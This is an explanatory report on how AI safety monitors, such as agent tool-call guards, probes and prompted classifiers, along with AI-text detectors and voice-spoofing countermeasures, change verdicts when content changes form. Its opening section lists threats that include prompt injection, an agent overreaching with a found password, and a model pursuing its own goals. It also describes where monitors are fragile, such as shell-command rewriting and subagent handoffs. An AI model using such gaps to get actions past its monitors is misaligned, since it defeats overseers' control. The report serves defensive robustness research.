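# How well monitors of AI outputs survive benign changes to the content they read

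## What the monitor reads and what a benign transformation changes

In AI safety, a monitor is any system that reads an AI's outputs or internal activity and judges whether they are safe. Developers use monitors above all for agents, language models that act by calling tools: programs that send an email, move money or reserve a room. A monitor always reads a proposed action in some particular form, and the same action can take several. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room at the Riverside Hotel. The agent can issue the booking in any of these ways:

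```
JSON tool call:   {"tool": "reserve_hotel", "args": {"hotel": "Riverside"}}
Python code:      reserve_hotel(hotel="Riverside")
Shell command:    reserve-hotel --hotel Riverside
```

Each line reserves the same room. In the JSON version, the monitor reads the name of a booking tool and a labelled argument. In the other two, the agent calls a general-purpose tool for running code or commands, and the booking is a string inside that call. *TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) uses a hotel reservation as its example of this change, and reports that some monitors block far more harmless actions when calls are written as shell commands.

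Monitors exist because an agent's output is untrusted, meaning nobody has yet established that the action is one the user would want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report on the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an action may be dangerous. The agent may overreach, for example by using a password it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. A web page or file may contain planted instructions that redirect the agent (prompt injection). Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not then see in practice. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) adds the malicious user, whose harmful request the agent carries out as asked. The monitor usually cannot tell which of these reasons applies, and must decide from the proposed action and some context.

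### Guards, probes and prompted models

A guard is a language model that classifies a message or an action as safe or unsafe. The widely used Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard take a prompt or a chat response and classify it by a list of harms. A step-level guard judges each tool call before the agent executes it, and needs more context. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained for this job, takes the user's request, the earlier actions and their results, and the agent's proposed next action. It returns a short analysis, judgements on whether the request is harmful and whether the action stems from a third party's attack, and a rating of safe, controversial or unsafe. Guards for chat messages do this job badly. Mou and colleagues tested guards on 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks under prompt injection. TS-Guard caught 89.5% of the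 unsafe steps, while Llama Guard caught 21.9%.

An activation probe does not take text as input at all. While a language model processes a passage, it computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe is a small classifier that works on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, start from the simplest kind, which takes the activations x of each of the n tokens from one middle layer, multiplies them by a learned set of weights w and averages the results:

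score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The probe then adds a constant, maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and flags the passage if that value exceeds a threshold. Probes are cheap to run because the monitored model has already computed the activations. The Google DeepMind team put the cost of its best probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language model doing the same job. Those probes detect cyberattack requests in what users type, and the team left probes on the model's outputs to future work. A probe has no special protection against changes of form, because different wording produces different tokens and therefore different activations.

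A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that gets the monitoring task from written instructions. The developer appends the content to be checked to a fixed prompt, and a program extracts the verdict from the model's reply. In the auto mode of Claude Code, a Claude model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and answers with a single token, yes to block or no to allow. If it answers yes, the model rereads the same input and reasons in writing before it decides. New sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode from 14 August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

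The categories of guard and prompted model overlap. A general-purpose model that returns a verdict on a tool call does the same job as a guard, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger call it one. The useful distinction is between these general-purpose models and specialised guards, which developers trained to judge messages or actions.

Monitors differ at least as much in what they receive. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by its view (the part of the record it sees), its cadence (how often it looks) and its scoring function, with a threshold that turns the score into a flag. The monitored channel is the content within that view, in the form the monitor receives it. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the tools' results from its classifier's input, partly so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.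 Rewording the agent's prose therefore cannot affect that classifier's verdict, though rewriting the tool call can. TS-Guard receives both the agent's prose and the tools' results. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) separates the trusted channel, which is the user's request, from the untrusted channel of tool outputs, web pages and files. A user who switches from English to Turkish changes only the trusted channel, and the action the guard has to judge stays the same.

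### Four families of benign transformation

A benign transformation changes the form of content, without intent to deceive, and leaves its correct label (safe or unsafe) unchanged. Preserving the label is the hard condition to meet. If a translation of the hotel request drops the words "only if I can cancel", the task is different, so a changed verdict doesn't show that the monitor reacted to the change of form.

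People phrase the same request in different ways, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger built English versions that were terse, long and polite, or mistyped in every twelfth word. Users also write in whatever language they speak, while guard prompts and the benchmarks on which developers train and test specialised guards are in English. To hold the labels fixed, they required every translation to keep file names, dates, account numbers and amounts unchanged, and to add no words of urgency or permission.

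Developers re-encode actions mostly for engineering convenience. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), a paper on agent design, let agents call the same tools through Python code, a JSON object or a plain line of text. Code has since become more common. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models perform the same tasks through JSON calls and through Python scripts, and 11 did at least as well with scripts. They report that JSON is still the dominant interface in deployed agents. A team that switches its agent from JSON to Python to improve accuracy changes every action its monitor reads, and may well not think of the monitor.

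Routing work through tools in a different way can change what passes through the model's context. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that fetches a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer record. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside services.) With direct tool calls, the full transcript goes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the agent writes a short program instead, the transcript passes between the services without entering the model's context. Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* describes a similar design at Cloudflare, which turns the tools into a programming interface and asks the model for code. The customer record is the same either way, but the agent's log, which the monitor reads, contains two calls and a long document in the first case and a few lines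 of code in the second.

Routing also fits the definition imperfectly. When an agent delegates part of its task to a subagent, its instruction replaces the user's message, so, as Anthropic points out, every task looks fully authorised from inside the subagent. The action's correct label stays the same, but the monitor has lost some of the information it would need to find that label. If its verdict changes after such a handoff, the cause may be missing evidence more than sensitivity to form, and better training on varied forms would not restore that evidence.

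A benign transformation arises from cost, language or habit, whereas in deliberate evasion someone chooses a form because it gets unsafe content past the monitor. Because a benign transformation is made without regard to the monitor, it can cause the monitor to flag safe content as easily as to miss unsafe content.

### Fake speech and the telephone line

Speech researchers have studied a version of this problem for longer. A spoofing countermeasure is a classifier that separates bona fide speech, which comes from a real speaker, from speech synthesised from text, speech converted from another person's voice, and replayed recordings. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for these classifiers that has run since 2015. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, which a bank might use to confirm a caller's identity from the voice. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019)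 reports 63 participating teams in the third edition, and *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) covers the fifth. The benign transformations in this field are codecs, which compress and decompress sound for telephone networks and media files. A caller does not choose the codec, and genuine speech is still genuine after passing through one. Delgado, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2021*, therefore sent both genuine and fake speech across telephone and internet-telephony networks, compressed other recordings with media formats such as MP3 and M4A, and did not tell the teams which codec had processed which file.

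### Counting errors and flips

The accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues report for TS-Guard on the AgentDojo steps work out to these counts:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | 315 | 37 | 352 |
| Benign steps | 64 | 804 | 868 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the monitor catches, here 315 of 352, or 89.5%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags, here 64 of 868, or 7.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign items that the monitor rightly allows (92.6%), which comes to 91.1%. Averaging the two keeps a guard from scoring well just by allowing nearly everything. On the same steps, Qwen3Guard caught only 1.7% of the unsafe ones but still had a plain accuracy of 70.6%, because 71% of the steps are benign. Its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

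The operating point is the false-positive rate and recall that a monitor has at its deployed threshold. Two operating points of one system can differ widely. The quick yes-or-no stage of Anthropic's classifier flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a small set of 52 real cases. Adding the reasoning stage lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4%, which cut needless blocks from 850 to 40, but raised the share of missed actions to 17%. Because a deployer can tolerate blocking only a small fraction of harmless traffic, Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%.

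ASVspoof results are mostly reported as an equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. ASVspoof treats bona fide speech as the positive class, so a "miss" in its papers is a genuine speaker turned away, which counts as a false positive in this report. The EER is the same under either convention. Finding the equal-error threshold requires the correct labels of the test data, which no one has in deployment. The EER can also hide the effect of a benign change, since a codec that lowered every score by the same amount would leave it unchanged while changing the errors at a fixed threshold. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that international standards for biometric testing have deprecated the measure. Where a countermeasure works together with a speaker verifier, ASVspoof uses the minimum tandem detection cost function (min t-DCF),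 which weights the combined system's errors by their assumed frequency and cost, at the countermeasure threshold where the total is lowest.

Unlike these measures, the verdict flip rate compares each item with its own rewritten version. It is the share of items whose verdict changes when only their form changes. Suppose someone rewrites the 1,220 steps in the table, and TS-Guard now blocks 20 benign steps that it used to allow and allows 20 benign steps that it used to block. The false-positive rate is still 7.4%, although 40 of the 1,220 verdicts (3.3%) have flipped. The flip rate is also incomplete without error rates, because a guard that blocks everything has a flip rate of zero.

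Some flips are noise, because hosted language models can give different answers to identical input, and even a stray space changes the tokens. Careful studies therefore include a placebo condition, a trivial edit that measures how often the monitor's verdict changes from noise alone, and subtract that rate from the real transformation's flip rate. In *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger added one trailing space to each AgentDojo action. This flipped none of the verdicts from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.4% from TS-Guard and 4.1% from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. If the monitor in the invented example were as noisy as the last two, its 40 flips would not be evidence that the transformation had any effect.

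The question is whether a monitor with a fixed threshold gives the same verdict on an item with a known label when only the item's form changes. The threshold must stay fixed because a deployed monitor applies one setting to everything it receives. Using the labels to choose a new threshold for each language or codec would instead measure how well the monitor could do if its operator always knew which form was coming.

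## Theory: why a change that keeps the meaning can change the verdict

A benign transformation gives a monitor different content to score, and the verdict flips if the new score falls on the other side of the threshold. This can happen in four ways. The transformation may destroy the evidence. It may disturb a cue that the monitor should not have relied on. It may move all scores by a similar amount while the threshold stays fixed. Or it may add the kind of trace the monitor is meant to detect. Each mechanism needs a different fix and produces a different pattern in the error rates.

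### Lost evidence

Narrowband telephone codecs are a clear example. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. An ordinary telephone line carries 8,000 samples per second, which halves the limit to 4,000 hertz. If a synthetic voice differs from a real one only by faint artefacts at 6,000 hertz, the codec removes the difference. Software can add plausible high frequencies afterwards, but it estimates them from the low ones, so they contain nothing about the original artefacts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *ASVspoof 2021: Towards Spoofed and Deepfake Speech Detection in the Wild* that the ten best systems in the 2021 challenge did worse with narrowband codecs than with wideband ones. For one voice-conversion attack that was hard to detect even in clean recordings, the median min t-DCF (an error measure where higher is worse) rose from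 about 0.4 without a codec to over 0.8 on the public telephone network.

No classifier can recover evidence that a transformation destroys. Any classifier for the transformed content works equally well on the original if we apply the transformation first, so the best classifier for the original is at least as good as the best one for the transformed version. If the transformation is reversible, the same argument also runs in the other direction, and no evidence is lost. For example, switching from JSON to Python cannot destroy evidence, because a simple rule turns a Python call that books a room back into the JSON call. A program that moves a meeting transcript between two services can destroy it, because the transcript never reaches the log that the monitor reads.

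The limit has a precise form. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) states the resulting bound for detectors of machine-written text:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(human text, machine text)

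A transformation that destroys evidence lowers the right-hand side of the bound, and no threshold or training method can compensate for that. But the bound applies to one text at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that two distributions can be close for single sentences and far apart for large collections of them. A detector might therefore identify an automated Twitter account even if its individual posts are nearly indistinguishable from human ones.

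If a change removes the evidence that monitors rely on, every monitor gets worse at every threshold, and training on transformed examples does not help. The ASVspoof result is consistent with lost evidence but does not prove it, because part of the drop in performance may come from unfamiliar sound. The teams had only clean speech to train on, although they could run it through codecs themselves.

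### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. Some ASVspoof systems, for instance, used the length of the silence around an utterance. A transformation that changes the cue then changes the verdict, although the real evidence is still there.

Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, traced a shortcut of this kind in a detector of machine-written Kazakh. Ozaman built the detector by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model, on passages by people and by four AI models. The AI passages were somewhat shorter, with 18.5% of them under 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. At its default threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% when Ozaman cut them to their first 50 words. Ozaman then trained a variant with many of the human passages cut to lengths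 typical of AI output, which reduced false flags on 50-word excerpts from 26.9% to 13.2%. Length was therefore part of the cause, but evidently not all of it, since short texts also give the detector less evidence.

If a detector relies on a shortcut, its errors follow the cue and shrink when developers train it on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Finding the cue is the hard part. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) found that detectors of AI-written local news associated dense proper nouns and a lively narrative style with human journalists, and it reports a false positive rate of 16.95% on Wikipedia articles. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes that many detectors have learned to tell particular collections of text apart, not to recognize machine writing in general. Developers can't rely on a detector's confidence to reveal errors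 either. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a detector performed worse on subject areas absent from its training data, yet 99.4% of its outputs there were within 0.05 of complete certainty.

### Shifted scores and a fixed threshold

A monitor can also fail while keeping all its ability to tell safe from unsafe. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around a mean of 0 for benign items and 3 for unsafe items. The monitor flags everything above a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the means, so both error rates are 6.7%. Now suppose a change of form adds 1 to some or all of the scores, and the operator leaves the threshold alone because they don't know about the shift.

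| Scores that rise by 1 | False positives at 1.5 | Misses at 1.5 | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| All | 30.9% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Half of each class, results pooled | 18.8% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Benign items only | 30.9% | 6.7% | 15.9% |

When all scores rise by 1, nearly a third of harmless actions are on the wrong side of the threshold, but the EER doesn't change. A threshold of 2.5 on the new scores flags exactly the items that 1.5 flagged on the old ones, so the same pairs of error rates remain available. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove this for any change that keeps the scores in the same order, whether it adds a constant or stretches the scale. A study that reports only the EER for each form would make this monitor look perfectly robust. It needs to report false positives and misses at the threshold that the operator set beforehand.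 Reporting flips is also informative, since a uniform rise moves items only from allowed to blocked: here, 24% of the benign items and 6% of the unsafe ones.

Pooling the two forms misleads in the opposite direction, by making a shift in scores look like a loss of discrimination. If half the traffic arrives in the new form, the pooled EER is 9.1%, even though the monitor separates the classes within each form as well as before. Researchers therefore need to report the EER for each form as well as for the pool. A pooled EER well above the separate ones suggests that the scores have shifted.

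When only the benign scores rise, the classes move closer together, and even the best threshold gives 15.9% false positives and 15.9% false negatives. The old threshold gives 30.9% false positives, the same as when both classes shifted. A new threshold fully repairs the monitor if both classes shifted, but only partly if just the benign scores did. An experimenter has to transform both harmful and harmless items to tell these cases apart.

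Zhou and Wang's measurements come close to the uniform case. They took a published spoofing countermeasure with an EER of 0.21% on ASVspoof 2019 data, fixed its threshold there, and ran it on In-the-Wild, a corpus of 31,779 genuine and fake recordings. The EER rose to 11.2%, which suggests a weakened but usable system, but at the fixed threshold the countermeasure rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech and accepted 0.3% of the fakes. These are different recordings from a different source, so the experiment doesn't isolate a change of form, and the higher EER means that the countermeasure also ranked the recordings less accurately. But most of the wrongful rejections came from keeping the old threshold.

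Labelled examples make this fault easy to repair. Ozaman's Kazakh detector scores a random AI passage higher than a random human one with probability 0.998. (This probability is called the AUROC; 0.5 is chance. Like the EER, it doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount.) Resetting the threshold using only 391 unseen human passages cut false positives from 7.6% to 0.8%, while recall for the AI models in the training data stayed at 98.8%. Repair without labels is much riskier. One method that Zhou and Wang tried treats the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, and sets the threshold between them. It reduced wrongful rejections on In-the-Wild from 78.7% to 47.3%, but on a sample from ASVspoof 2021 in which 96% of the recordings were fake, it accepted every fake.

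### Traces that the transformation adds

Some transformations add the features that a detector is supposed to find. Neural codecs, which compress speech with the same kind of network that some voice generators use, do this to genuine recordings. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (Xiao, Lux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equal error rate rises from 10.67% to 22.06% when the genuine speech has passed through a neural codec.

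The counterpart in writing is a person who asks a chatbot to tidy up a draft. Saha and Feizi (*Almost AI, Almost Human*, 2025) collected 300 human texts from before language models were common, had five models polish them to different degrees, and discarded versions whose meaning had drifted according to an automatic similarity score. They then ran 12 detectors on the remaining 14,713 polished texts. GLTR, a detector that measures how predictable each word is to a language model, flagged 6.83% of the untouched human texts as machine-written. It flagged 40.87% of the versions polished by GPT-4o when the model was instructed to make extremely minor changes.

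Since unsafe or fake items already carry the trace, the transformation should mainly raise the scores of benign ones, as in the last row of the table. Heavier transformation should also leave a stronger trace. *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025) found this with a classifier trained to recognise machine-altered text, whose accuracy grew as the paraphrased share of a document rose from 20% to 100%. Saha and Feizi mostly did not find this pattern. Fast-DetectGPT, which also works from word probabilities, flagged 10.07% of texts when the polishing model was told to change 1% of the words and 9.59% when it was told to change 75%. Perhaps a light first pass already leaves most of the trace. In Saha and Feizi's printed example, GPT-4o adds commas and capitals and puts asterisks around film titles. A human copy-editor might have made many of the same corrections, and the study has no human-edited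 versions for comparison.

### Labels about origin and labels about meaning

Whether GLTR is wrong about a polished text depends on what its label means. "Machine-written" describes how a text came to exist. A person and a language model can write the same sentence, letter for letter, so the text alone can't settle which of them wrote it. "Harmful" describes what an action would do in its context, so two people who disagree about where harm begins can settle it by looking at the action and its circumstances.

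A text's origin is also hard to label when more than one person or model has worked on it. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, compare published definitions and find no agreement on whether text that a model has paraphrased or translated counts. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) separates three tasks that users of detectors tend to treat as one: judging whether a text resembles machine writing, working out how it was produced, and vouching for who wrote it and in what circumstances. It cites a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%, and it fell to 11.6% after AI editing. AI editing therefore made these essays look more human and Saha and Feizi's texts look less human, which is much easier to explain if the detectors measure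 style rather than origin.

The distinction implies that monitors that read meaning should be more stable under benign transformations than detectors that read surface traces. Let m(x) be the meaning of some content x, including its context, and let T be a benign transformation, so that m(T(x)) = m(x). If a monitor's score depends only on m(x), T does not change the score, and the monitor's verdict flip rate is zero. A detector of surface traces computes its score from word frequencies or sound spectra, which T usually changes. T can erase all traces of the content's origin while leaving its meaning intact.

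The prediction can fail for several reasons. A classifier trained on labels about meaning can still learn to rely on form. If most of the shell commands in a guard's training data came from attacks, shell syntax predicts harm in that data, and training will reward the guard for using it. A monitor may also understand some forms better than others. If it understands English better than Turkish, it may misjudge a Turkish request for that reason alone. Form can also carry information about risk, since a general-purpose shell can do far more damage than a hotel booking tool. A monitor that flags shell commands more readily may therefore be right on average but still misjudge a hotel booking.

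It could also fail because a trace detector is perfectly stable under any transformation that leaves its trace intact. A fair test compares the flip rates of both kinds of system under the same transformation, after subtracting the flips that a placebo edit produces.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text fall between guards and spoofing countermeasures. Like guards, they take text as input and could in principle use all of its meaning. But they judge the text's origin, as spoofing countermeasures do, and the meaning of an essay is weak evidence of who wrote it. Earlier benchmarks such as RAID (2024), with 6.2 million texts, mostly compared purely human text with purely machine-written text. More recent studies examine the same document before and after an edit.

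The largest is Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers of English from a professional editing company, each in its original form and as edited by a native speaker. The company's rules told editors to preserve the meaning and barred them from using AI for anything beyond catching mechanical errors. Both versions are thus human-written, and for the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022 there is little doubt about it, because ChatGPT was not yet in general use. A detector of origin should give both versions the same verdict. These are the shares it wrongly flagged in that period, for six of the 13 detectors:

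| Detector | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

After the same edits, Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ scored text as more machine-like, while MAGE and RADAR scored it as less machine-like. The first two use the probabilities that language models give to words, and the other two are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, the detectors can't all be measuring a single property of machine authorship. MAGE's average score also fell further with more editing, by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.214 in the most edited fifth.

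The directions of these changes are more reliable than their sizes. MAGE's drop for the same years is 9.1 percentage points here but 13.0 in a second table in the paper. Park and colleagues also applied one threshold of 0.5 to every detector after rescaling the scores, so Log-rank flags everything and cannot show any effect. The rates are totals, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the share of verdicts that flipped may be higher than the change in the rate. Without AI-written manuscripts that went through the same editing, we can't tell whether MAGE became more accurate or just more lenient.

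For *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional editors revise 2,187 texts by ten language models. Binoculars, one of the best detectors they tested, separated the machine texts from human ones with an AUROC of 0.84 before the experts' revision and 0.61 after it. When GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 revised the texts instead, the AUROC stayed near 0.8. Human editing removed traces of machine origin that machine editing left in place or replaced. However, the editors changed more than the form of the texts, because they also corrected factual errors, and they changed about 70% of the text on average.

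Some detectors of a text's origin are less sensitive to such changes. *CEAID* (2025), a benchmark for Central European languages, found that paraphrasing misled detectors based on word statistics but hardly affected those fine-tuned for the task. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates how much AI editing each word has undergone, and its overall score stays almost the same when one person edits another's writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) sorts text into human, AI-polished and AI-generated. It classified at most 3% of AI-polished peer reviews as AI-generated, and detected at least 90% of the reviews that a model had written.

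*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) helps to explain why a third category works. The researchers had three models edit 1,000 human documents with 31 prompts, including paraphrase, and measured 14 style features in the 273,420 results. Text that a model writes from scratch has an unusually varied vocabulary and evenly spread word frequencies. Edited text barely shares these features. Its main peculiarity is a lower proportion of content words, which matters little for recognising generated text. A simple classifier on the 14 features distinguished edited text from generated text with an AUROC of 0.98, but from human text with only 0.80. A detector with only two categories must label polished writing as either human or generated, and the label depends on which features the detector uses.

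This evidence only partly supports the prediction about meaning. The fragile detectors fail in the way one would expect of systems that rely on style. But the stable detectors also judge origin, so relying on traces of origin does not by itself make a detector unstable. Its stability depends on whether the transformation alters the particular traces it uses.

### Finding the mechanism in a given monitor

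Theory gives the possible causes of a flipped verdict, but not which one is at work in a particular monitor. Error rates alone usually don't show this either, though an experiment can sometimes narrow it down. Kazakhstan writes Kazakh in Cyrillic but is officially moving to a Latin alphabet, so Ozaman transliterated 901 test passages, human and AI-written, into Latin script without changing any words. The mDeBERTa detector's recall, at a threshold set on Cyrillic text, dropped to zero. Its AUROC was 0.384, worse than chance, so a uniform shift of scores can't explain the failure. When Ozaman converted the passages back to Cyrillic with a set of rules, recall was 99.0% without retraining. The Latin text had therefore kept the information the detector needed, and the remaining explanation is that the detector had learned cues tied to one script. People's own Latin spelling is less regular than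 a program's, so the rules would probably convert less of it correctly.

The cause is less clear for agent monitors. Demirkiran and Ernstberger observed that some monitors block far more harmless actions when the actions are written as shell commands, and three of the mechanisms could explain this. The monitors may treat shell syntax as a shortcut to harm, their scores may rise for everything in that form, or they may be set to detect the execution of arbitrary code, which the rewriting adds. Lost evidence can't be the explanation if the command keeps the tool's name and all its arguments, because the rewriting is then reversible. Many of these monitors return only a yes or a no, so experimenters can't inspect their scores, but they can still count the misses. If a monitor also catches more of the harmful actions once they are shell commands, a general rise in scores is the likelier explanation,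 and a different threshold or a less cautious instruction might be enough to fix it. If it catches no more of them than before, harmless commands have become harder to tell from harmful ones, and moving the threshold will only trade false alarms for misses.

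## Blind speech challenges: detectors tested over telephone lines

Spoofing countermeasures return a score for every recording, so researchers can measure the effect of a change of form in more detail than they can with a guard that returns only yes or no. For several years, though, the field's main benchmark, the ASVspoof challenges, contained no such change. The 2015 and 2019 challenges each had a logical access task, in which fake speech enters the verification system directly as a digital signal, without passing through a loudspeaker and a microphone. The recordings in both tasks had no background noise, and none had gone through a codec or a telephone network.

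The genuine speech in the 2019 challenge came from VCTK, a corpus of read English, and the generators that produced the fake speech were trained on the same corpus. Training a countermeasure on one part of the data and testing it on another therefore introduced new attacks but no new kind of recording. A countermeasure that had learned to accept only speech that sounded like VCTK would still have done well.

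### Changing only the recording device

In *An Empirical Study on Channel Effects for Synthetic Voice Spoofing Countermeasure Systems*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) trained three leading countermeasures on 2019 data and tested them on ASVspoof 2015 and on the Voice Conversion Challenge 2020, a multilingual contest in making one speaker sound like another. EERs rose from 2% to 5% on the 2019 test set to between 25% and 42% on the other two. Score plots for ResNet-OC, the most accurate of the three on 2019 data, showed that most fakes still scored as fakes, whatever their source. But genuine speech from the two unfamiliar sources scored far lower than genuine speech from 2019, and its scores overlapped with those of the fakes. At a fixed threshold, the extra errors would therefore be mostly false positives. ResNet-OC's training sets a tight boundary around genuine speech, which may make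 it especially likely to reject genuine speech that sounds different.

These datasets differ in speakers, languages and attacks, any of which could explain the errors. Zhang and colleagues suspected the channel, meaning everything that recording and transmission do to a sound. To isolate it, they filtered the 2019 recordings, both genuine and fake, with the impulse responses of 12 devices. An impulse response measures how a device alters sound, so filtering a recording with a telephone's impulse response makes it sound as if that telephone had recorded it. They used no codecs, noise or room echo, and kept the words, speakers and attacks the same.

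| Test recordings | LCNN | ResNet | ResNet-OC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, as recorded | 3.25% | 5.23% | 2.29% |
| 2019, through 12 simulated devices (average EER) | 27.75% | 48.78% | 40.46% |

An EER of 50% is chance. The team computed the EER separately for each device, each with its own threshold, so a uniform shift of scores can't explain the result. The filtered audio also still contained usable evidence. Zhang and colleagues retrained ResNet-OC with copies of the training data filtered through ten of the devices, and tested it on the two left out. Its EER fell from 55.0% to 3.6% on one and from 49.2% to 4.4% on the other. The original ResNet-OC had evidently learned to depend on how the 2019 recordings sounded.

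The same retraining reduced the EER on the Voice Conversion Challenge recordings only from 41.7% to 30.5%, so the channel accounts for part of the gap between datasets. The languages or harder attacks may account for the rest.

### How the 2021 telephone test worked

ASVspoof 2021 used real telephone systems instead of simulated devices. The organisers, Delgado and colleagues, used the same source corpus and 13 attack algorithms as the 2019 test set, and tested the recordings in seven conditions. Internet calls ran through Asterisk, a widely used software telephone exchange. Calls over the public telephone network started from a mobile phone in Spain, and the organisers could neither choose nor identify all the codecs along the way.

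| Condition | Samples per second | Bit rate (kbit/s) | In the practice phase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 16,000 | – | Yes |
| A-law, internet | 8,000 | 64 | Yes |
| Public telephone network, then internet | 8,000 | partly unknown | Yes |
| G.722, internet | 16,000 | 64 | Yes |
| µ-law, internet | 8,000 | 64 | No |
| GSM, internet | 8,000 | 13 | No |
| Opus, internet | 16,000 | about 16 | No |

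Genuine and fake speech both went through the telephone systems, so a detector could not score well merely by recognising telephone sound. Because each condition contains both classes, it yields its own rates of false positives and misses. The mix of speakers and attacks is the same in every condition, so the organisers can attribute differences in errors between conditions to encoding and transmission. The condition without a codec repeats the 2019 set-up, which provides a clean reference for every system within the same test.

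Under the evaluation plan by Delgado and colleagues, teams could train only on the clean 2019 training and development data. They could not use models trained on other speech, but they could process the permitted recordings with codec software, noise samples and impulse responses. The results therefore measure how well teams can prepare for telephone lines they have no recordings from, not how a countermeasure performs if its developers never considered telephones.

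The teams worked under conditions much like those a deployed monitor faces. They received all files in one format at 16,000 samples per second and were not told the codec. They had to score each recording separately and could not adapt their systems to the test data.

The organisers ran the challenge in two phases and kept the correct labels secret in both. For six weeks, teams could submit up to three sets of scores a day and see their results on a sample from the first four conditions. The final phase lasted four days, allowed one submission per team, and added three codecs that had not appeared before. Teams could tune their systems to the first four conditions by trial and error, but a system tuned too closely to them would make more errors in the final phase.

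### Results by phase and by channel

The best entry had an EER of 1.32% in the final phase, and the next best had 2.77%. Delgado and colleagues also ran four baselines, reference systems trained on the clean data without transformed copies. The best baseline, a neural network labelled B03, had an EER of 9.26%. Of the 37 entries from teams, 18 beat B03 on min t-DCF, the challenge's main measure.

For most systems the final phase was only slightly harder than the practice phase, in which the winner's EER had been 0.89% and B03's had been 8.90%. But the EERs of ten of the 41 entries rose by more than five percentage points. One team, T25, had the second-best min t-DCF in practice but finished 27th, as its EER went from 2.03% to 13.75%. Delgado and colleagues think the difference between the known and withheld conditions probably caused such drops in performance. The published scores don't show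 whether T25's system could no longer tell genuine from fake speech under the new codecs, or whether its scores for those codecs had all shifted up or down together. Either would raise an EER that pools all conditions.

The ten best entries did worse on narrowband lines than on wideband ones, and worst on GSM and the public telephone network. For A18, a voice-conversion attack, their median min t-DCF rose from about 0.4 to over 0.8 on the public network. That rise is large, since a value of 1 means that the speaker verifier would do no worse without the countermeasure. Over GSM, the median for A18 was about 0.7. Distance made almost no difference, with similar errors for calls within a local network, from France to Italy and from France to Singapore.

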